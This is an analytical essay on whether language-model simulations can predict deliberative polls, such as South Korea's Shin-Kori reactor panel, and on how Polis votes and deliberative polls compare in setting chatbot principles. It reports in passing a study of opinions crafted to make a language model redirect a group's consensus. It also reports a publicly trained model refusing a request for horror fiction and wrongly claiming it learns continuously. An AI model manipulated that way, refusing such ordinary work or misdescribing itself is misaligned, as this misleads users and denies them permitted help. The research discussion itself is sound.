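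### The Shin-Kori panel

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, organisers invited 500 people and 478 came to an orientation in September. They received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter by each side. The final session lasted three days in October, and 471 people voted. The World Nuclear Association's *South Korean public gives strong support for construction of new reactors* (2017), a press statement from the industry's trade body, reports that 59.5 percent supported resuming construction. President Moon said he would respect the result.

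Among panel members who chose a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent before they received any information, 59.3 percent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 percent after the three-day session. Over the same period, the undecided share of the whole panel fell from 35.8 to 3.3 percent, while support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent and support for halting from about 28 to 39 percent. The split among those who chose a side changed little because both sides gained supporters roughly in proportion to their initial size.

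### Six models try to reproduce it

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether language models could reproduce these opinions. For each of six models, they created 498 agents, each instructed to answer as one citizen. Each agent's profile listed a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, taken from that person's first survey. The researchers chose the records to match the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion.

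The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case and answered again. They then debated in 83 groups of six for three rounds, answering again after each round. Two variations used the same agents. In the monologue condition, each agent spoke three times but saw only its own earlier contributions. In the restated condition, each agent debated after being reminded which side its real respondent had first chosen, if any.

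The table shows the percentage for resuming among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After debate | After monologue | After restated debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
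| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

Only Claude-Haiku-5.5's initial answers were within sampling error of the panel's. Information moved the panel slightly towards resuming, but it moved five of the six models towards halting, by up to 28 points. After the debate, all six had a majority for halting, so a government relying on any of them would have wrongly predicted the panel's decision.

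The split among decided people in an ordinary first poll would have predicted the final figure to within about 2 points, while the models missed it by 10 to 29 points after debating. Because the split hardly moved, this comparison can't show whether a model could predict a large shift, only that models can produce large shifts that never happened.

Debating did not reliably help either. Monologues ended closer to the real panel than debates did in four models, and debates ended closer in two. Reminding agents of the respondents' first answers brought every model closer, mainly because agents took the side they were given. When that side conflicted with the answer an agent had given after the summaries, 88 to 100 percent of agents finished on the side in the reminder, so this condition largely reproduced the survey data that went into it.

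All six models correctly stated the real outcome when asked directly, so Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fictional plant name. No model came more than 2 points closer to the panel. Even if a model did match an old poll, it might only be repeating a result from its training data. A convincing test therefore needs a poll held after the model's training ended.

The conditions were unfavourable to the models. Their summaries were about 340 Korean characters long, they had no experts to question, and the researchers had switched off their step-by-step reasoning. The committee that ran the poll never released individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether the agents at least changed sides when the people they represented did.

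### Agents that talk without persuading each other

Other experiments in the same study help to explain the failure. The researchers gave 640 invented Korean citizens eight policy questions from national surveys. Their answers were far too uniform. Nearly all of GPT-6-sol's citizens preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61 percent of real respondents. The average gap between invented and real citizens was 31 points for GPT-6-sol and ranged from 23 to 31 points across the six models. GPT-6-sol's citizens also failed to reproduce differences between demographic groups, matching the direction of the real difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversing it in 51.

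The models did better at ordering groups in the Shin-Kori data, getting between 17 and 21 of the 21 comparisons right. Those profiles included party, which may have helped.

When the simulated citizens debated, they replied to each other's points and 35 to 50 percent of them changed sides. But with five of the six models, the groups' final opinions were nearly the same when the citizens could not see each other's contributions. Other language models rated GPT-6-sol's monologues at least as highly as its debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good, so a thoughtful transcript is not evidence that the citizens influenced one another.

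A further test gave each Shin-Kori agent one argument against its position and varied only the supposed source. With GPT-6-sol, 93 percent of agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own last contribution, 75 percent when it had no source, 34 percent when it came from an expert and 18 percent when it came from another participant. In the other five models, too, fewer agents switched when the argument came from another participant than when it had no source. Real participants behave differently. In the college event that Goyal and colleagues studied, even people who stayed silent tended to move with their group.

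Training on real conversations can reduce such errors. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 Americans discussing 107 topics in groups of four. Each person gave a private opinion on a six-point scale, chatted with the other three in turn, then gave a private opinion again. The researchers built an agent for each person and compared its final opinion with the real one. This tests predictions against people's opinions after discussion, although the sessions lasted only about half an hour and had no briefing or experts.

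Agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, converged more than people did. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.34 among the agents, compared with 0.10 among people. These agents responded too strongly to their partners, whereas Jang and colleagues' agents discounted theirs, so the error seems to depend on the model and the set-up. Further training on what people had written reduced this drop to 0.06. Training also helped on topics the model had not seen, but the model still made errors in predicting how individuals would change their opinions.

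### Representatives for real people

In some systems, an agent takes part on a real person's behalf. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) consider an agent a good representative if the process reaches an outcome worth as much to the participants as the one they would have reached themselves, even if the agent doesn't copy the person's words.

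Jarrett and colleagues trained models on data from 1,828 people in the Habermas Machine experiments to write each person's critique of a draft statement, and tested them on 462 others. When the models' critiques replaced those of a whole group, the approval that a model predicted for the revised statement fell little or not at all. They did not test whether the agents could predict a change of view. They intend the agents for simulations, and warn against using them as substitutes for human accountability.

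*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used Brazilians' choices between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on these choices predicted ones people had not yet made, and did so more accurately than a rule assuming that people always prefer their own side's proposals. A similar model might fill in missing Polis votes better than averages do. But the models predicted initial preferences, and the study did not compare these predictions with people's opinions after deliberation.

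*Habermolt*, published in May 2026, describes a working public platform. An agent interviews its user and stores a written memory of their views. It checks the open deliberations at regular intervals and joins those where it judges that it has enough information. In each one, it writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The platform uses the Schulze method to select the winning statement, and users can edit anything their agent has contributed.

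The platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 8 of the 91 users with agents on the platform had ever revised an opinion.

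*Habermolt* was not checked against what its users would think after deliberating, and its developers say they cannot yet tell whether it changes anyone's views. When a user edits an opinion, the platform cannot distinguish a change of mind from a correction of a mistake by the AI agent representing them. The agents work from what users have already told them, so for now the platform is closer to aggregating first opinions than to predicting considered ones.

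*Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, June 2026) describes a simulator that does not model opinion change. Each artificial voter gets a random opinion between −1 and 1. Voters with a positive number vote yes and the rest vote no, whatever arguments they see. The simulator measures the share of available reasons that appear in the list shown to each voter. With 1,000 voters, the average share was 81 percent with 20 arguments from each side and 46 percent with five. This measure could help a voting site decide which arguments to show people. The experiments involved no human voters, so the results were not compared with real opinions after deliberation.

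### What would a predictor have to learn?

It would have to learn who moves, in which direction and on which issues.

Predicting how people's answers will change is harder than it looks, because much of the apparent change is noise. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Goyal and colleagues measured this as the correlation between a person's first answer and their later change, with the sign reversed. In the 2022 Meta poll, the median was 0.591 among participants and 0.582 among controls, who never deliberated. Two sets of random answers would give about 0.71. A model trained only on participants would learn to predict this moderation and could appear accurate without having learned anything about deliberation.

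The direction in which opinion moves depends partly on what people happen to say. In the 2021 college event, a statistical model explained 53 percent of the variation in how far groups moved, using their initial opinions, the topic and features of the discussion. Those features can't be known before the discussion takes place. Chance events in individual groups should partly cancel out across a whole poll, so the overall direction should be easier to predict than one group's.

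Predicting how far deliberation will shift overall support for a proposal requires data on many issues, because each question provides only one example. The two Meta polls and the American polls of 2019 and 2025 together had 8,572 participants and 8,541 controls, but included only 227 questions, many on closely related subjects. The conversations in *DEBATE* cover 107 more topics, though without a control group or balanced materials.

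### The case for better models

The strongest argument for prediction is that a capable model could anticipate why people would change their minds. It could read the briefing materials beforehand and identify the objections likely to matter, such as the cost of free tuition in Pennsylvania. Without simulating a debate, it could also learn from past deliberative polls how a proposal's wording, its briefing materials and participants' initial opinions relate to the final result.

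None of the agents in the Shin-Kori test had such training. Jarrett and colleagues found that both training on human data and larger models improved their representatives, and Chuang and colleagues also found that training helped. A forecast of the total can be accurate even when its predictions for individuals are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

In the chatbot experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, opinions tended to shift as they had in earlier deliberative polls, which also suggests that considered opinion is partly predictable. Because the experiment used real people, it supports a halfway method in which a few hundred people discuss an issue with an AI and a model adjusts the result.

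A fair test would be to publish forecasts for every proposal before a deliberative poll, then compare their accuracy with that of assuming opinion won't change. On the 32 Pennsylvania proposals with published results, that assumption was wrong by 11 points on average, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Even a perfect forecast of statewide opinion would miss the results of a sample of 175 by around 3 points on average from sampling error alone.

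### What people lose when nobody deliberates

Even if a model passed that test repeatedly, its forecasts would not give people a chance to object or learn. A panel member can tell an expert that the briefing misses something, or ask for an exception, as Austria's assembly did for heat pumps, but a forecast covers only the options its designers included. *Habermolt* points out that people who are simulated cannot see or correct what a model attributes to them, and Jang and colleagues argue against substituting simulated participants for the public in policy decisions.

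Supporters of prediction could reply that a mini-public also excludes nearly everyone. Only 471 South Koreans voted on the reactors, and Fishkin's claim about what the whole public would think is also a prediction. But those voters knew what they had heard and could explain their votes to others. A citizen who disagrees with a forecast has nobody to ask for its reasons, and may suspect that its designers chose the answer.

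Forecasts can also be manipulated. Gudiño-Rosero studied attacks in which someone writes an opinion designed to make a language model redirect the group's consensus. Any forecast that relies on written opinions from the public faces this risk.

As forecasts improved, governments would be more tempted to stop holding deliberations. But without deliberations, there would be no new results for training and checking the model. If a government relied on the forecast alone for an issue, nobody could find out whether that forecast was wrong.

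## Do bridging votes and deliberation agree on how AI should behave?

People have already voted and deliberated on how AI should behave, so a comparison can use real results instead of simulated ones. In 2023 Anthropic used Polis to let Americans choose principles for a chatbot, and Meta held a deliberative poll in the United States and three other countries on how chatbots should treat their users. Participants in both favoured openness and respect for privacy. But the vote produced short, unconditional rules, while participants in the deliberative poll mostly judged proposals with conditions attached, such as whether the user had given permission.

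### From Polis votes to a trained model

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. A language model compares pairs of possible responses using a list of written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. This list is called a constitution, and a small group of developers chose the principles in Anthropic's original version.

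To find out what the public would choose, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that brings public input into decisions about technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The 1,002 participants matched US adults in age, gender, income and region, but they probably knew more about AI than the average American. The screening questions admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot rounds without this filter had attracted too many useless submissions.

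The organisers wrote 21 opening statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could add their own. After moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant ideas, 275 statements remained. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so a typical voter responded to roughly one statement in seven.

Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus. To decide how many to keep, they counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and went down the public's list until they had the same number. The cut-off score was 0.723. With two groups, a statement needed at least 72 percent agreement in each to pass, and about 85 percent in both would have been just enough. This threshold was based on the length of Anthropic's document, not on a judgment about how much agreement a principle should have. The researchers then merged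 similar statements and reworded them as 75 principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The scoring reduces this problem compared with a plain count, since a large majority in one group could not outvote the other. But it did not protect a minority scattered across both groups. A principle could have passed without the agreement of about 15 percent of each group.

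Statements about honesty, balance, privacy and avoiding harm won enough agreement to produce several principles. The public also wanted chatbots to be accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically mention. Few people agreed that AI "should have emotion" or should be an ordained minister. The two opinion groups disagreed about whether AI should put the common good before individual rights, and about the opposite proposal, to put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare, and neither proposal became a principle.

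It also leaves out other contested subjects. None of the 75 principles mentions democracy, free speech, marginalised communities or historical injustice, although the opening statements covered all four. A chatbot will still get questions about free speech, and its answers will depend on its other principles and the rest of its training, so leaving a divisive principle out of the constitution does not make the chatbot neutral on the subject.

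The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with an especially large difference on disability. Human raters found the models about equally helpful but rated Anthropic's slightly more harmless, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

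The public's model also more often refused to give political opinions. This probably explains why its answers to survey questions resembled those of Americans slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Asking the public for principles therefore did not produce a model that answers as the public would. The demand for impartiality suggests that many people do not want a chatbot to hold the same opinions as they do.

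The experiment shows that a developer can train a model on principles from a public vote. Because the paper appeared well before Anthropic published its January 2026 constitution, it cannot show whether any of these principles influenced that document.

### Deliberative polls on chatbots and agents

Less than two weeks after Anthropic announced its results in October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held their online weekend on generative AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. The control group had 1,108 people. Goyal and colleagues' analysis of opinion change at the same event covers 1,529 participants.

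Most opinions moved little. The researchers compared the participants' change on 36 questions with the control group's change in the same country. The difference was statistically significant on 11 questions in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. That is 30 of 144 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation clearly had some effect, but it was not detectable on most questions.

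The order of the proposals was even more stable. On the 34 questions that asked for support on a scale from 0 to 10, the rank correlation between average ratings before and after the weekend was about 0.97 among American participants and about 0.94 even in Spain, where opinions moved most. In the American polls on general politics, it was 0.84 in 2019 and 0.83 in 2025. Those polls reported on different kinds of proposals, including many that the researchers had selected because they divided the parties, so the gap does not prove that opinions about AI are unusually firm. But the high correlations for the AI proposals are hard to explain if people's first opinions about chatbots are close to random.

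Later forums dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. According to Meta, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed in October 2024 how proactive and personalised agents should be. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the forum expanded in November 2025 to include Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft alongside Meta, and 503 people from the United States and India took part. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants in both countries preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture, as long as the agents ask about it instead of guessing from location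 or language.

These summaries describe conclusions but not how much support each had before and after deliberation, so they cannot show whether a vote would have reached the same conclusions. Other deliberative polls have less in common with the Anthropic vote because they are more about public policy than about how a chatbot should behave. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists one in Taiwan on using AI to improve the integrity of information. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers.

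### Where the questions overlap

The best comparison is between the Anthropic vote and the American part of Meta's 2023 poll, because both took place in the United States in 2023. The table lists some of the public's principles beside the percentage of American deliberators who supported related proposals before and after the weekend.

| Topic | Principle from the vote | Support in the deliberative poll (%) |
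|---|---|---|
| Saying it is an AI | Identify itself as an AI and do not deceive | Tell users with every response: 34 → 19<br>Periodically: 27 → 37<br>When they first register: 30 → 39 |
| Personal data | Invade privacy as little as possible | Use past conversations without telling the user: 44 → 34<br>If the user knows: 67 → 75<br>If the user knows and can delete them: 67 → 78 |
| Taking sides | Give balanced information that reflects all sides | Draw on the user's national organisations, whatever their human rights record: 35 → 39<br>Only if consistent with human rights: 51 → 62 |
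| Acting like a human | None | Be as human-like as possible without telling the user: 23 → 19<br>If the user knows: 47 → 52 |
| Offensive content | Be respectful, courteous and friendly | Be inoffensive by default: 63 → 67<br>Let an entertaining character say offensive things: 45 → 53<br>Let an assistant do so: 42 → 38 |

Both the vote and the deliberation supported having an AI disclose that it is an AI. Almost no American deliberators thought users should just assume they were talking to a machine. Their most popular choice before the weekend was a notice with every response, but afterwards it was a notice at registration. The principle from the vote came partly from a statement that AI should "always identify itself as AI immediately". People who agreed with that statement might have wanted a reminder in every answer or only a notice at the start, so a designer could choose either and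 still claim public support.

The results on personal data are also compatible, and the deliberative poll again gives a designer more specific guidance. A large majority of deliberators wanted a chatbot to use past conversations to improve the service, provided that users knew and could delete their history, whereas "Invade privacy as little as possible" could mean that it should forget every conversation. Support for using past conversations secretly fell. The changes on both proposals and the move away from constant reminders were significantly larger than in the control group, which makes them the firmest American results in the table. The other changes could have come from answering the questions twice.

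The two methods overlap less on whether AI should take sides. The vote produced several principles about objectivity, including one that favours facts over opinions. The deliberative poll covered whose perspectives a chatbot should use when describing the considerations on each side, but not whether it should give an opinion. Deliberators were more willing to have chatbots use the perspectives of national organisations if this excluded views that conflicted with human rights or marginalised some groups. They seem to have wanted limits on balance, which the Polis wording "all sides" does not mention. Nobody asked Polis voters whether they meant "all sides" literally, and the two results would conflict only if they did.

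Neither process found agreement on how human a chatbot should seem. One opening statement in the Polis conversation was that AI should not act as if it had a human identity, but no principle in the final constitution repeats this. In the deliberative poll, Americans were almost evenly divided on whether chatbots should be human-like, both before the weekend (39 percent for, 39 percent against) and after it (43 percent for, 39 percent against). The absence of a principle correctly signals this division, but it does not show that most people in the poll opposed making chatbots as human-like as possible if users were not told.

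Other countries did not always follow the American pattern. Support for human-like chatbots rose from 38 to 54 percent in Spain but fell from 42 to 40 percent in Germany. For the version in which users know they are talking to a chatbot, support in Spain also rose significantly more than in the control group. A constitution based on an American vote might therefore match what Americans conclude after deliberation but not what Spaniards conclude.

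The comparison has several limits. Anthropic's screening kept out people who had paid little attention to AI, whereas about 40 percent of the American deliberators had never used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. YouGov recruited the deliberators from an opt-in panel, and only 41 percent of the Americans it invited took part. The vote and the deliberation also used different wording on every topic. A principle can be missing from the constitution either because nobody proposed it or because too few people agreed with it. The comparison can show whether the two sets of conclusions are compatible, but not how accurately the vote predicted the deliberation.

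### Agreeing on a principle and agreeing on its application

People can agree that a chatbot should be honest but disagree about whether a particular answer is honest enough. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their own model provides examples of it.

One of the public's principles was to choose the response that is "least scary". When asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Participants who agreed that AI should not be scary may have been thinking of threats or of machines taking control. They may not have considered horror fiction, and voting on a single sentence gave them no reason to.

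Another principle favoured the response that most indicates "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model answered that it learned continuously and became smarter with more data. The other model correctly answered that its knowledge came from its training and did not change through conversation. The public had also voted for truthfulness, so the public model's answer followed one popular principle but broke another. The researchers picked these single answers to illustrate differences between the models, so they do not show how often such failures happen. *C3AI* (2025) and Huang and colleagues both point out that the experiment did not establish how closely a model follows any specific principle.

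Votes on individual principles also don't show which one people would put first when two conflict. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his rash needs urgent treatment. The principle of being as helpful as possible favours a best guess, while the principle of not giving information without high confidence favours telling him to ask a doctor. If 90 percent of voters agree with each principle, at least 80 percent agree with both, but those people could divide in any proportion over which should give way. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left such trade-offs to the model. They also gave all the principles equal weight, although participants surely cared more about some than others.

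According to *C3AI*, earlier research by Kundu and colleagues found that a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. Giving voters more specific statements would remove some ambiguity, but it would also require many more statements. A rule for medical questions might need exceptions for emergencies, for children and for people who cannot reach a doctor. With several hundred such statements, most people would vote on only a small fraction.

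Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, or asking them to judge responses in particular cases. This could work on Polis without any discussion. Voters could see the refused horror story beside the principle that led to the refusal, then decide whether to keep the principle. Huang and colleagues also suggest letting participants deliberate, which they think could give "a more reflective public voice". People can learn what a rule does from examples, but discussion also lets them hear why somebody else would accept a result they dislike.

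Deliberative polls also leave a gap between principle and application. Participants in the 2025 forum accepted riskier uses of agents if there were safeguards for privacy and user control, but "safeguards" covers many designs. An agent that asks for approval before every payment would annoy people who use it to pay for parking, and if it asks only above a certain amount, somebody has to choose that amount. A deliberative poll gets closer to these decisions because its proposals include conditions and its briefing materials describe the drawbacks. But it still ends with ratings of general proposals that experts and organisers wrote in advance.

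### How settled are first opinions about AI?

AI is arguably among the worst subjects for a vote without deliberation. People tend to change their minds more on unfamiliar issues, and in 2023 many had barely used a chatbot. A quick vote on a new technology may therefore record little more than a reaction to the wording. Unfamiliarity was a problem in Anthropic's pilot rounds, so the researchers excluded people who were unfamiliar with the subject. In Meta's poll, the share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the United States. Revel and Pénigaud think that most systems for combining opinions require little or no reflection from participants.

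The opposing argument is that people do not need to understand language models to know how they want to be treated. They already have views on lying, prying, rudeness and discrimination, and can apply these to a machine. If so, agreement on such principles should be broad and stable, and deliberation should matter mainly for trade-offs and hard cases.

The high scores in the Anthropic vote fit this second view. The median statement scored 0.70, which corresponds to about 84 percent agreement in each group if the groups agreed equally. Agreement was broad, but nobody asked the voters again, so we don't know whether it would have survived discussion. Some statements may also have been easy to support, since few people would vote against a chatbot that is fair or has good qualities, whatever they thought those words meant.

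The deliberative poll is better evidence about stability, and it supports part of each argument. The order of the proposals hardly changed, which counts against the view that first opinions about AI are worthless. But the proposals were mostly about conditions and trade-offs, where deliberation should change opinions most if the second argument is right. Even on these proposals, Americans' average ratings moved by only about 0.3 points on the 10-point scale.

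The exceptions are informative, though. The proposals on which American opinion moved significantly more than in the control group concerned matters that people may not have thought through before:

- how often a reminder becomes a nuisance
- what a company does with stored conversations
- whether users can delete them
- which sources a chatbot should cite

Opinion reversed on the use of stored conversations without telling the user. Before the weekend, 44 percent of Americans were in favour and 36 percent were against. Afterwards, 34 percent were in favour and 52 percent were against. The principle from the Anthropic vote, to invade privacy as little as possible, fits the answer after deliberation better. On this question, a broad principle may have been a better guide to considered opinion than first reactions to the specific policy were. One example cannot establish a general rule, but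 it is a reason not to assume that specific questions are always better than broad ones.

Deliberation also led some people without an opinion to form one. On using past conversations that the user can delete, the share of Americans who answered "don't know" fell 8 points, from 11 to 3 percent. Support rose by 11 points, while opposition fell by only 3. Since passes lower a statement's score on Polis, some proposals about AI may have fallen short of the cutoff because voters had not yet formed a view. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which of their statements drew the most passes, but they published the data needed to do so.

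Meta's results and Anthropic's come from different people, so comparing them cannot show how much of any difference comes from deliberation. Gelauff notes that publications comparing digital participation methods are rare. The Collective Intelligence Project has come closer to a matched pair. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round of Global Dialogues, the project's consultation of people around the world, that it developed together with the 2025 forum on agents. The round and the forum covered the same topic with different participants.

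A direct test would randomly divide one representative sample into three groups. One would vote on Polis, one would deliberate, and one would answer the same questionnaire twice with nothing in between. All three would judge the same broad principles, conditional rules such as those on stored conversations, and actual chatbot responses, including awkward ones like the refused horror story. If the argument for stable principles is right, the vote and the deliberation should agree closely on the principles and less closely on the rules and responses. If they also disagreed on the principles, a developer could not safely use a vote even for the first draft of a constitution.
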